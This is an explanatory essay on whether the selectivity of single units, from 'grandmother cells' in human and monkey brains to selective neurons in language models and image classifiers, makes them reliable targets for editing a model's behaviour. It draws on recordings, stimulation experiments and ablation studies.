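# Does the selectivity of single units make editing a model's behaviour reliable?

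## What is a selective unit, and what makes one a reliable handle for editing?

A selective unit is an element of a network, such as a brain cell or an artificial neuron, that responds strongly to one category of input and weakly or not at all to the rest. Neuroscientists have argued about such cells since the 1960s, and researchers now find selective artificial neurons in language models. Someone editing a trained model may want to change one fact or behaviour and leave everything else alone. A unit that responds only to that fact looks like the obvious place to make the change.

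The best-known name for these cells, "grandmother cells", comes from a story about this kind of edit. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students about an imaginary Russian neurosurgeon who had found some 18,000 brain cells that responded only to a mother. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) reprints the story from a letter Lettvin wrote later. The surgeon's patient is Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, who is troubled by his mother. The surgeon removes all of these cells and then interviews Portnoy in the recovery room. Portnoy remembers his father, a red dress that used to walk around the house, and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays. He can't remember who wore the dress, who cooked the blintzes or whom his father married. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

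In the story, the cells responded to any mother, whether living, stuffed, photographed or drawn, yet after they were removed Portnoy lost only the concept of his own mother and could still conceive of mothers in general. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, finds the same ambiguity in the later literature, where "grandmother cell" sometimes means a cell for *my* grandmother and sometimes a cell for *any* grandmother. In model editing, this is the difference between changing one fact and changing a whole category.

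*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports no known case of a real patient who, like Portnoy, lost recognition of one highly familiar object, and treats this as evidence against the idea that such cells play a causal role. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Gross points out, many cells might respond to the same grandmother. Losing one or two would then change little, and a stroke would have to damage all of them and spare their neighbours to erase recognition of her alone.

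### What a neuron reads and what it writes

An artificial network turns an input into numbers, layer by layer. A unit's activation is the number it takes on for a given input, so it changes with the input. The weights are the numbers that determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model runs.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from it and adds that update back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

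Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, or MLP, which contains thousands of neurons. In the simplest design every neuron has two weight vectors: *r*, which it reads with, and *w*, which it writes. If *x* is the current state of the residual stream, then

activation: *a* = φ(*r* · *x* + *b*)

contribution to the residual stream: *a* × *w*

Here *b* is a constant and φ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron "detects a pattern" only in the sense that *r* · *x* is large when *x* points in the direction of *r*. The block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant. A block usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster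 and colleagues compared a neuron's two vectors to the key and value of a memory. They conjectured that the key matches a pattern in the text and the value represents the tokens likely to follow it.

In this design, *w* need not resemble *r*. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares what neurons read with what they write in 12 recent models. These models use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors and multiply the two results after passing one through a smooth function similar to ReLU. One neuron in the model OLMo-7B detects that *review* is likely to come next and strengthens that prediction. Another detects predictions such as *today* or *nowadays* when *these* is absent, and then writes *these*, which makes sense because of the phrase "these days". A researcher who looked only at what activates the second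 neuron would label it "the present time" and might be surprised by the effect of turning it up.

In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the neurons write clearly along, or clearly against, a direction they read. Gerstner and Schütze counted neurons with a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5, a cutoff they call permissive. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite. Many of the remaining neurons show a weaker overlap between what they read and what they write. Gated neurons can also have strongly negative activations, so the same neuron can add its vector in one context and subtract it in another.

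The gap shows up in behaviour too. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an internal direction that activates on text about business competition but pushes the output towards *war*, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The paper also tests labels for many directions by turning up one direction, letting the model write, and having a second model use only the label to pick that text out from two others. For one set of directions in Gemma-2, the second model picked the right text 49 per cent of the time with labels based on activating inputs and 56 per cent with labels based on the tokens each direction promotes, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Labels based on activating inputs were better for predicting which inputs activate a direction.

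### Measuring selectivity

A simple index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience, puts a number on selectivity. Take the unit's mean activation for each class of input. Call the highest of these means *m*, and the mean over all the other classes *n*. Then

selectivity = (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *n*)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to a single class scores 1. (The range assumes activations that never go below zero, which holds for ReLU units but not for gated ones.)

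Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 8 on text about chess and 1 on each of cookery, law, football and weather. Its selectivity is (8 − 1) / (8 + 1), or about 0.78. A second unit with means of 8 on chess, 4 on football and 0 on the other three topics has the same selectivity, because its mean over the four topics other than chess is also 1. But the second unit is half as active on football as on chess, so editing it would probably disrupt the model's behaviour on football too. Morcos and colleagues point out a different limitation, which is that a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) uses the same index and repeats the caveat. For editing, the larger omission is that the formula doesn't include *w*, so the index measures only what the unit responds to.

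Some neurons in language models are very selective. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons whose activation patterns recur across independently trained models. They used the activations of one such neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. That neuron alone scored 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items that are selected (1 is perfect). A second neuron, which also activates on JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random choice. A neuron can therefore look like a JavaScript neuron from the examples that activate it and still be nearly useless for detecting JavaScript.

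As models grow, these recurring neurons become more selective but make up a smaller share of all neurons. Their number rises with roughly the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the total, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many recurring ones. Dravid and colleagues used the JavaScript neuron to sort training data for another model. They did not use it to change how Pythia writes JavaScript, which a handle for editing would have to do.

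### Local, sparse and population codes

Whether a unit can serve as a handle also depends on how the rest of the network represents the same thing. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) classifies codes by the fraction of units active at one time. In a local code, each item has its own unit, just as each letter has its own key on a keyboard. In a dense code, about half the units are active for any item, as in the binary ASCII codes for characters. A sparse code is between the two: each item activates a small subset of units, and the subsets overlap somewhat. *N* on-off units can distinguish *N* items with a local code and 2ᴺ with a dense one.

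The grandmother-cell view, usually called localist coding, is at the local end of the range from local to distributed codes. Each unit stands for one thing, and an observer can interpret it without looking at any other unit. In population coding, or distributed coding, a pattern across many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, add that a local code may use several units for one item, provided those units serve no other item. They also distinguish selectivity, which describes how one unit responds across many inputs, from sparseness, which describes how many units respond to a single input.

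Standing for one thing is not quite the same as responding to one thing. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, describes a model of reading that has a separate unit for each of about 30,000 words. The unit for DOG responds most strongly to DOG, but LOG, FOG and JOG also raise it above its baseline, and units in the model typically respond to about 50 words. This defends localist coding against the objection that real cells respond to too many things. It is less comforting for an editor, who would find that even a textbook localist unit is partly active on its neighbours. (The human "concept cells" that respond to one celebrity raise the same problem.)

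In language models, a handle for editing can be either a neuron or a feature. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector, fixed by the architecture. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property, and it may align with a single neuron or spread across thousands. A model can have more features than dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

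### Three ways to intervene

Ablation means switching a unit off to see what changes. Morcos and colleagues did this by clamping a unit's activation to a fixed value while leaving its weights untouched. They chose zero because clamping to the unit's average did more damage. Ablation can show that a network relies on a unit, but it cannot install a new fact.

Steering changes activations while the model runs, for instance by holding a feature at a high value or adding a vector to the residual stream. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the intervention ends. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that it is hard to find a strength that has an effect without ruining the text, and they tried several strengths for each feature.

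Model editing changes some of a model's weights, so the change persists without further intervention. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is close to steering, because changing the written vectors of an MLP block has the same effect on any input as an addition to the residual stream, scaled by the activations on that input. If an edit replaces a single neuron's *w* with *w* + *d*, the neuron adds an extra *a* × *d* on every input. For the chess-and-football unit above, that is an average of 8*d* on text about chess and 4*d* on text about football. This is the best case for selectivity, because editing a unit's written vector has no effect where the unit is inactive.

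### Five tests for a handle

Suppose a model has learned that Mara Lindqvist works for Northgate Bank, whose only office is in Leeds. She then moves to Calder Rail, whose only office is in York, and someone edits the model to reflect the change. Five tests distinguish the ways the edit could succeed or fail.

| Test | What the editor asks afterwards | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Mara Lindqvist works for ..." | Calder Rail |
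| Generality | "Who pays Mara Lindqvist's salary?" | Calder Rail |
| Locality | "Who employs Tom Okafor?" (a former colleague of hers) | Northgate Bank, as before |
| Propagation | "In which city is Mara Lindqvist's office?" | York |
| Durability | The same questions after further training, and in wordings nobody tried at first | The same answers |

The editing literature uses "reliability" more narrowly. Liu and colleagues, following earlier work, define it as the edit success rate, which measures only efficacy. They report it beside generalization and locality and combine the three in a harmonic mean, so a very low score on any one sharply lowers the combined score. They also score editing methods after 1,000 consecutive edits, which partly tests durability. But a method could score perfectly on all three measures and the edited model could still place Mara's office in Leeds. For someone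 who has to use the edited model, a reliable handle is one that passes all five tests.

High selectivity bears directly only on locality. If a neuron is active for Mara and inactive for Tom, editing its written vector won't change the model's answer about Tom's employer. But its answer about Mara's birthplace may also change if the neuron responds to everything about her. Efficacy depends on *d* and how later layers use it. Generality requires the neuron to be active for every reasonable way of asking, and a neuron with a high average over a category may still be inactive for some of them. Durability depends on how later training changes the weights.

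Selectivity may even hinder propagation. Földiák's comparison of codes lists two properties of local coding, no interference between items and no generalization, which both follow from the items sharing nothing. If the model stored Mara's employer and her office city in separate, unconnected units, an edit to her employer would be perfectly contained, so the model would still give her office city as Leeds.

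## What does brain research say about single cells and populations?

The clearest examples of cells that respond to one particular person come from people with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail to control the seizures, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain for a week or more to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the tips can also record individual cells firing. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded cells in the medial temporal lobe of eight such patients. This region includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

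### Cells that respond to one person

In a screening session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. If at least one unit responded to a picture, the researchers later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing. These test sessions used about 89 pictures of about 14 people or things, and each picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

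Across 21 test sessions the researchers recorded 993 units. Only 132 of them responded to any picture at all, and 51 of those responded to varied pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. Eight of the 132 responded both to a person or thing and to its written name, and to no other name. (About two-thirds of the 993 "units" were the mixed signal of several neighbouring cells. Among the 51, 30 were single cells.)

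One cell in the hippocampus fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It averaged nearly five spikes per picture and was almost silent before the pictures appeared and during most of the others. A cell in another patient fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name, but not to other images of Catwoman. A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the Opera House, so this response does not count against the unit's selectivity. These units seem to respond to what the patient thinks the picture shows.

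The Aniston cell did not respond to pictures of her together with Brad Pitt. A surgeon who wanted to change everything the patient associates with Aniston would need a target that is active whenever the patient thinks of her, and even this famous cell did not meet that requirement.

The function of such a cell is also unclear. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Recognising a face therefore probably doesn't depend on these cells. They may matter more for turning what someone sees into a lasting memory. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, their firing reveals who is in a picture but generally not which picture of that person it is. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that a full memory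 involves both these cells and others in the neocortex that carry the sensory detail. On that account, a patient whose Aniston cells were removed would still largely know what Aniston looks like.

### How many things does an Aniston cell respond to?

Finding an Aniston cell at all is evidence that the cell responds to more than Aniston. Researchers screened 993 units, using 94 pictures per session, and found 132 that responded to at least one picture. If a patient knew 10,000 people and things, and every cell responded to exactly one of them, the pictures would have a 94 in 10,000 chance of including the right one for any given cell, so about nine units should respond. If the patient knew 30,000, the expected number would fall to three.

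The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose pictures that the patients knew well, and more cells may respond to familiar things. But the gap is large. Even *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, a chapter that defends the advantages of grandmother cells, concedes that the hit rate for finding them "seems too high".

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this intuition into an estimate in 2006. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the things a person knows that make a given cell respond. Before seeing any data, they treated every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a cell then responds to *k* of *N* pictures, the probability of each value of *a* is proportional to

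*a*ᵏ × (1 − *a*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, this expression peaks at *a* = 1 per cent, where it is about 37 times as large as at *a* = 0.01 per cent, the value for a cell that responds to one thing in 10,000. So although the single response makes the cell look like a grandmother cell, it is evidence that the cell is not one.

Most cells respond to nothing in a session, and that has to count too. Waydo and colleagues therefore extended the method to whole sessions and applied it to 1,425 units from 11 patients. Their average estimate of *a* was 0.54 per cent, and they thought the true value most likely lay between 0.2 and 1 per cent. The rest is multiplication:

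- 0.0054 × 10,000 known things = 54 things per cell
- 0.0054 × 30,000 known things = 162 things per cell
- 0.0054 × 1 billion cells in the region = 5.4 million cells per thing

They rounded the first two figures to between 50 and 150, the range that later papers repeat.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. Some recorded cells may play no part in representing objects, and when the researchers left out half the unresponsive cells, the estimate of *a* rose to 0.9 per cent. But an electrode picks up only cells that fire, and many of the cells around it are silent throughout a session, so Waydo and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound. They add that the cells might signal that something is familiar or recent rather than what it is, in which case each might respond to only a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking.

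A more serious objection concerns the assumption that all the cells share one value of *a*. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, reanalysed the 2005 recordings and allowed for two populations. The best fit had fewer than 5 per cent of the detected cells taking part in a distributed code. The rest responded so rarely that each could stand for a single thing, and together, after an allowance for silent cells, they could cover 100,000 categories or more. The original model does have a weakness that fits this explanation. It predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, and the real sessions had about eight, which between them responded to nearly as many pictures as the model expected from 16. Cells that differ widely in how much they respond to would produce that pattern. (So would several pictures of the same person, if the analysis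 counted them separately.)

An average can hide how selective most cells are. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 cells each respond to one thing in ten, and the other 950 each respond to one thing in 100,000. The average response rate is about 0.5 per cent, close to the estimate above, although 95 per cent of the cells are almost perfectly selective. If a patient is shown 100 pictures, almost all of the 50 broad cells will respond to at least one, but only about one of the 950 narrow cells will.

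A search that presents a sample of inputs and keeps the units that respond will favour broad units, because a unit that responds to 100 things is up to 100 times as likely to be found as a unit that responds to one. This bias matters for anyone looking for a single unit to edit, and it holds whichever model of the hippocampus is right. Even if Collins and Jin are right that grandmother-like cells are common, a cell found this way may not be one of them.

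### Redundant copies and partial activation

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, whose localist model of reading appeared in the previous section, made the most sustained case for taking grandmother cells seriously in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). His version of localist coding allows several units to code for the same grandmother, any one of which is enough to confirm that she is present. A unit can also respond partially to similar things, as the DOG unit does to LOG, provided that it crosses a threshold only for its own item.

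Both allowances make the theory more believable but harder to test. David Plaut and James McClelland, two leading defenders of distributed models, replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that if units have redundant copies, many units become active for each thing, and if units respond partially to similar things, each unit is active for many things. Those are the two marks of a distributed code. An experimenter recording activity would therefore see much the same picture under either theory, and would have to test a cell on everything to prove that it responds to only one thing.

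They also reject Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the sampling estimate might all be views of the same person, because *a* is a fraction of distinct things. If a cell responded to 0.2 per cent of them and that amounted to one person, the patient would know only 1 / 0.002, or 500, people and things, which is far too few. This argument works for a cell with an average value of *a*, but it doesn't address the possibility that cells differ as much as Collins and Jin think.

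Plaut and McClelland's more useful point for someone editing a model is that Bowers's argument confuses activity with knowledge. In a network, activity corresponds to the activations, while knowledge is stored in the weights, which are the strengths of the connections. In a classic model of reading that McClelland helped build, units for letters feed units for whole words. The word TIME activates many units, including those for several letters and some similar words, but the knowledge that TIME is a word lies entirely in the connections of a single word unit. Deleting that unit removes the word from the model. Widespread activity can therefore come from knowledge stored in one place. A selective response is also compatible with knowledge spread over many connections, so an editor cannot tell from recordings alone where to make a change.

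If the millions of cells that respond to a typical picture include many copies that are each sufficient for recognition, a surgeon could not stop recognition by removing only one or two cells. This redundancy would also make editing difficult, because rewriting one copy would leave it inconsistent with the others.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as one thing. Nobody has a cell for the particular piece of toast they ate one morning, because nobody encounters the same piece twice. A localist could assign a cell to toast in general, but people can tell apart many kinds of toast, and however finely the theory divides them, some unit will still cover pieces that differ in ways that matter in some context. A localist could instead store every piece of toast separately and recognise a new one by its resemblance to all of them, but then knowledge of toast is again spread over many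 units.

Bowers has replied several times to the complaint that brains have too few cells for grandmother cell theory, most fully in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. The theory requires a unit for a specific tulip only if McClelland can identify that tulip among others. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the many lower-level cells active along with it represent the particular look of each flower. This reply is fair, but it leaves a practical difficulty for anyone editing a model. The size of the category a unit covers depends on what the brain or model has learned to distinguish, and a label such as "tulip" doesn't show how large that category is.

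Later recordings suggest that the medial temporal lobe carries information about categories across many cells. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at 100 images, ten from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the population's responses to some images could also categorise images it was not trained on, so the response to a new animal has something in common with the responses to other animals. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, a 2025 analysis of 721 hippocampal cells, found that a large share of the cells helped distinguish five visual categories, but each only in brief windows of time. Partial activation of localist units could explain some of this, as Plaut and McClelland would expect. For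 an intervention, the explanation matters less than the overlap, because changing cells that similar items share will affect those items too.

### Faces coded along axes

Monkeys have patches of cortex in which most cells respond to faces. These patches lie mainly in the inferotemporal cortex, near the end of the brain's visual pathway. In 2017 Chang and Tsao, in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reported that the cells there do not stand for individuals at all. The researchers described each face by its coordinates in a space of 50 dimensions, which captured such things as the position of the eyes and the texture of the skin. They then showed 2,000 faces to two macaques and recorded 205 cells, according to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*. Each cell's firing rate rose in proportion to a face's position along one axis of the space:

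firing rate = **c** · **f** + *c*₀

Here **f** is the list of the face's coordinates, **c** is the cell's preferred axis and *c*₀ is a constant. Apart from φ, this is the formula for an MLP neuron's response to its input.

Suppose a cell's rate is 10, plus 2 for each unit of nose width, plus 1 for each unit of eye spacing. Faces with coordinates (3, 0) and (1, 4) both give a rate of 16, so the cell's rate doesn't distinguish them, although the cell is highly selective for faces over other objects. A few hundred cells with different axes can together determine any face's coordinates, well enough for Chang and Tsao to work out from the cells' firing which face a monkey was looking at. *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, in The Scientist, quotes Doris Tsao on the idea that the cells code identities: "The neurons are doing something more abstract than that."

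Editing a cell like this would be a bad way to change what a monkey knows about one individual, because it would shift the apparent nose width and eye spacing of every face. The cell's low firing rates also carry information, since they indicate a face at the other end of the axis. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, from November 2026, describes cells in the visual cortex that use their whole firing range in this way, with one feature raising the rate and another lowering it. Such cells can contribute to the current response even when they are quiet.

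Bowers objected that Chang and Tsao had tested the wrong faces. Grandmother-cell theory is about how brains identify familiar things, and the monkeys had never met these people, so there was no reason to expect them to have a cell for each one. Bowers, Martin and Gale made the same argument in a peer-reviewed paper, *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. Rossion and Taubert (2017), who had no sympathy for grandmother cells, also criticised the study. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, a commentary with the same title as the original, they called the single-cell alternative a straw man and disputed that anyone had "cracked the code". Bowers agreed with their further point that a computer may be able to identify a face from the activity of cells that the brain doesn't use to recognise it.

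*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes Tsao, reports the missing experiment. The team recorded from three face patches while showing monkeys 1,000 unfamiliar faces mixed with 36 monkey faces that the animals had seen in pictures and videos every day for at least a month. Axes explained the responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces equally well, so familiarity had not turned the cells into detectors for individuals. This answers Bowers for these patches, but it doesn't rule out more selective cells further on, in the hippocampus, where the human examples come from.

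The experiment also found that cells in two of the three patches came to use different axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces, which neither side had predicted. The axes matched for roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, then diverged. A decoder trained on the later part of the response to unfamiliar faces did badly on familiar ones. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that face cells similarly began with the same axis for faces and other objects, then switched to a different one for faces about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. A researcher who infers such a cell's axis from its responses to objects, or from the first 100 milliseconds, will therefore get the wrong answer for its later response to a face.

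Even the size of a response can be a misleading sign of familiarity. Familiar faces produced weaker average responses than unfamiliar ones in one of She and colleagues' experiments, but stronger ones in another. The main difference was the mix of images, with 34 familiar and 16 unfamiliar in the first experiment, and 36 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar in the second. The change of axis was the same in both.

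### Leaving cells out of an analysis

The recordings described so far don't show what would happen without the selective cells, but one often-cited study seems to. In 2002 Elizabeth Thomas, Marc Van Hulle and Rufin Vogels analysed recordings of 219 inferotemporal cells from monkeys that had learned to sort pictures into trees and non-trees. Some cells responded only to trees or only to non-trees, and others responded to both but preferred one. A simple artificial network used the activity of all the cells to classify the pictures with 83 per cent accuracy. It did about as well when the researchers left out the 57 category-selective cells, but its accuracy fell sharply when they left out 49 of the broadly responding cells.

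No selective cell responded to every tree, so these cells failed on generality, one of the five tests. On average, they responded to a much smaller share of the pictures than the other cells did. Each was a reliable sign of a tree when it fired, but together they probably missed many trees. The broadly responding cells were individually ambiguous, but each carried some information about nearly every picture.

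Thomas and French (2016), whose argument from patients appears in the previous section, go further in *Grandmother cells* and conclude that such cells have little or no effect on recognition. They imagine a machine that uses a person's blood sugar, heart rate and other measurements to decide whether to serve pie, salad, noodles or steak. An extra output unit lights a lamp, red for pie and green for salad. The lamp predicts the meal perfectly, but removing it would not change what the machine serves.

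Thomas and French describe three ways grandmother cells might be wired into the brain. The cells might be dead ends, with no effect on behaviour. They might be a bottleneck, so that information affects behaviour almost entirely through them, and losing a few would wipe out recognition of one person. Or they might work alongside a distributed population that also drives behaviour directly, so that losing them would make little difference. Thomas and French think the last arrangement is the most likely.

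But leaving cells out of an analysis can't show whether the monkey's decision depends on them. The artificial network had direct access to every recorded cell, so it could read the broadly responding cells even if the monkey's own decision could draw on them only through the selective ones. The monkey also kept all its cells throughout, and the 57 that the researchers ignored were a tiny sample of those in its cortex. The study shows that information about the category was available without the selective cells, but not whether the brain uses that information. Its test also covered trees in general, so it provides little evidence about recognising one familiar tree.

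Thomas and French extend their argument from patients to Alzheimer's disease. They argue that because cells with similar preferences tend to lie close together in the visual cortex, early and local damage should sometimes destroy all the cells for one person and so produce the missing cases. Such clustering is doubtful in the medial temporal lobe, where Waydo and colleagues found no significant correlations between the cells they recorded together. On average, only about 4 per cent of pictures activated two or more of the recorded units. If the Aniston cells are scattered, local damage would miss most of them.

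### Driving cells in a living brain

Stimulation gives more direct evidence, because the experimenter changes the activity and then watches what the animal does. In 2006, Arash Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky tested monkeys that had learned to report whether a blurry, noisy picture showed a face. They passed a weak current through an electrode to drive a small cluster of inferotemporal cells, though the exact number can't be determined with this method. The current made the monkeys answer "face" more often at sites where the cells preferred faces, but not at other sites. The effect was larger where the cells were more selective, which is close to the best evidence one could expect for using selectivity to guide interventions. But the current drove a cluster rather than a single cell, and it affected reports of faces in general.

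Sebastian Moeller, Tsao and colleagues got a less clear-cut result in 2017, in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*. Their monkeys judged whether two pictures shown in succession were of the same thing. Stimulating the centre of a face patch, again with an uncounted number of cells, strongly disrupted these judgements for faces. It had no effect for many other objects, but it did for some, including apples, which are round like faces, and cartoon houses. It also affected the perception of certain objects that did not activate the stimulated patch at all. This is a problem for anyone who plans an edit from recordings, because stimulating a cell that doesn't respond to an object may still change how that object is perceived.

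In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to respond when they felt a weak current in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Then they made a single cell fire a short burst. The burst made the rats respond slightly more often than on trials with no stimulation, producing an extra response about 5 per cent of the time. The effect varied greatly from cell to cell, and it was stronger and less predictable for the cells that probably inhibit others. So one cell can change behaviour, but changing whether a rat reports feeling anything is very different from altering one particular belief or memory.

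The brain experiment closest to editing a model used a group of cells. In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues put mice in a harmless box and genetically labelled the cells that were active in one part of the hippocampus, which made those cells respond to light. Later they gave the mice foot shocks in a second box while using light to reactivate the labelled cells. The mice froze in fear when they were returned to the first box, although nothing bad had ever happened to them there. They did not freeze in the same way in a third box, so the false memory the researchers had created was specific to the first.

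The researchers labelled cells that were active during a particular experience, then used light to drive all the labelled cells within its reach. This activated a whole pattern at once, so they didn't need to know what any single cell responded to or find every copy. The same procedure in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, did not produce the false memory. Activity during the experience was therefore not enough, either, to identify a group of cells that could be used to produce it.

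Silencing cells can be just as hard to interpret. She and her colleagues injected a drug that shut down one face patch while they recorded from another that receives strong signals from it. Many cells in the second patch changed their firing substantially, some up and some down. Yet the researchers could still read a face's identity features and familiarity from the population about as well as before.

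### Does a cell keep its meaning?

An edit aimed at a cell will last only if the cell keeps the same role. In 2017, Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues tested whether cells do so by imaging the same cells in the parietal cortex of mice over several weeks. The mice had already learned to run through a virtual maze and turn left or right according to a visual cue. Each cell's relation to the task was mostly stable within a day, but over weeks many cells that had carried information about the maze or the choice stopped carrying it, and other cells began to. The mice still performed the task as well as before, and the population as a whole still carried the information. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

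Drift varies between brain areas. As She and colleagues note, studies of the inferotemporal cortex have emphasised that cells there keep their preferences for months. Yet the same cells can change axis within a fraction of a second and change back for the next picture. A cell can therefore be stable over months without being stable across conditions.

*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (2025) describes patients who learned two different stories about the same person or place. Nearly all the concept cells that responded to the person or place did so equally in both stories, and researchers could tell from the population's activity who or what the story was about, but not which story it was. This is encouraging for editing, because an intervention on such a cell should work in either story. However, it could not change one story and leave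 the other alone, which someone would want if only one of them had become false.

Memories of particular events may depend on other cells. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (November 2025) looked for signs that only a few cells respond strongly when a patient sees an item again. It found these signs only in the hippocampus, and only for items that the patient later remembered and that had raised the cells' firing when first presented. Which cells carry a memory thus seems to depend partly on how they were firing when it formed, so a map of cells' preferences from the day before might not show which ones will carry it.

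It is harder to establish how long a concept cell keeps responding to the same person. In the 2005 experiments, recording conditions could change within a few hours, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues ran each test session as soon as possible after the screening to improve their chances of recording the same cells. The electrodes were removed after seven to ten days.

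## Does a unit's selectivity predict what happens when it is removed?

In an artificial network, a researcher can switch off any unit, rerun the network on exactly the same inputs, and then switch the unit back on. Nobody can do this experiment on a patient or a monkey. If a network relies on its selective units, removing them should do more damage than removing other units.

Morcos and colleagues, who devised the selectivity index, tested in 2018 whether a unit's selectivity predicts the effect of removing it. They used three image classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits, one sorted small photographs into ten classes, and one sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The two photograph classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide many small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and the researchers counted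 each map as one unit. They set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on pictures it had not trained on.

Selectivity was almost useless for predicting how much removing a unit would harm the network. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the ten-class photograph network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units could be misleading.

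### Overall accuracy and single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also recorded accuracy for each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

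A hypothetical classifier shows how both groups could be right. It has 100 classes, with the same number of test pictures in each. A unit that responds to beds matters a great deal for two classes, while a unit that responds to edges helps a little with all of them.

| Class | Accuracy with all units | Without the bed unit | Without the edge unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 50% | 30% | 49% |
| Youth hostel | 50% | 30% | 49% |
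| Each of the other 98 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| Average of all 100 | 50% | 49.6% | 49% |

Removing the edge unit lowers overall accuracy by 1 point, while removing the bed unit lowers it by only 0.4, so the edge unit is more important by that measure. The bed unit is far more important if we measure the worst-hit class, where removing it lowers accuracy by 20 points, compared with 1 point for the edge unit. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet, where removing a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less but reduce accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

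With 365 classes, the worst-hit one could look bad partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer. These removals did less damage to their worst-hit classes, which suggests that the concentrated losses are a real property of the units.

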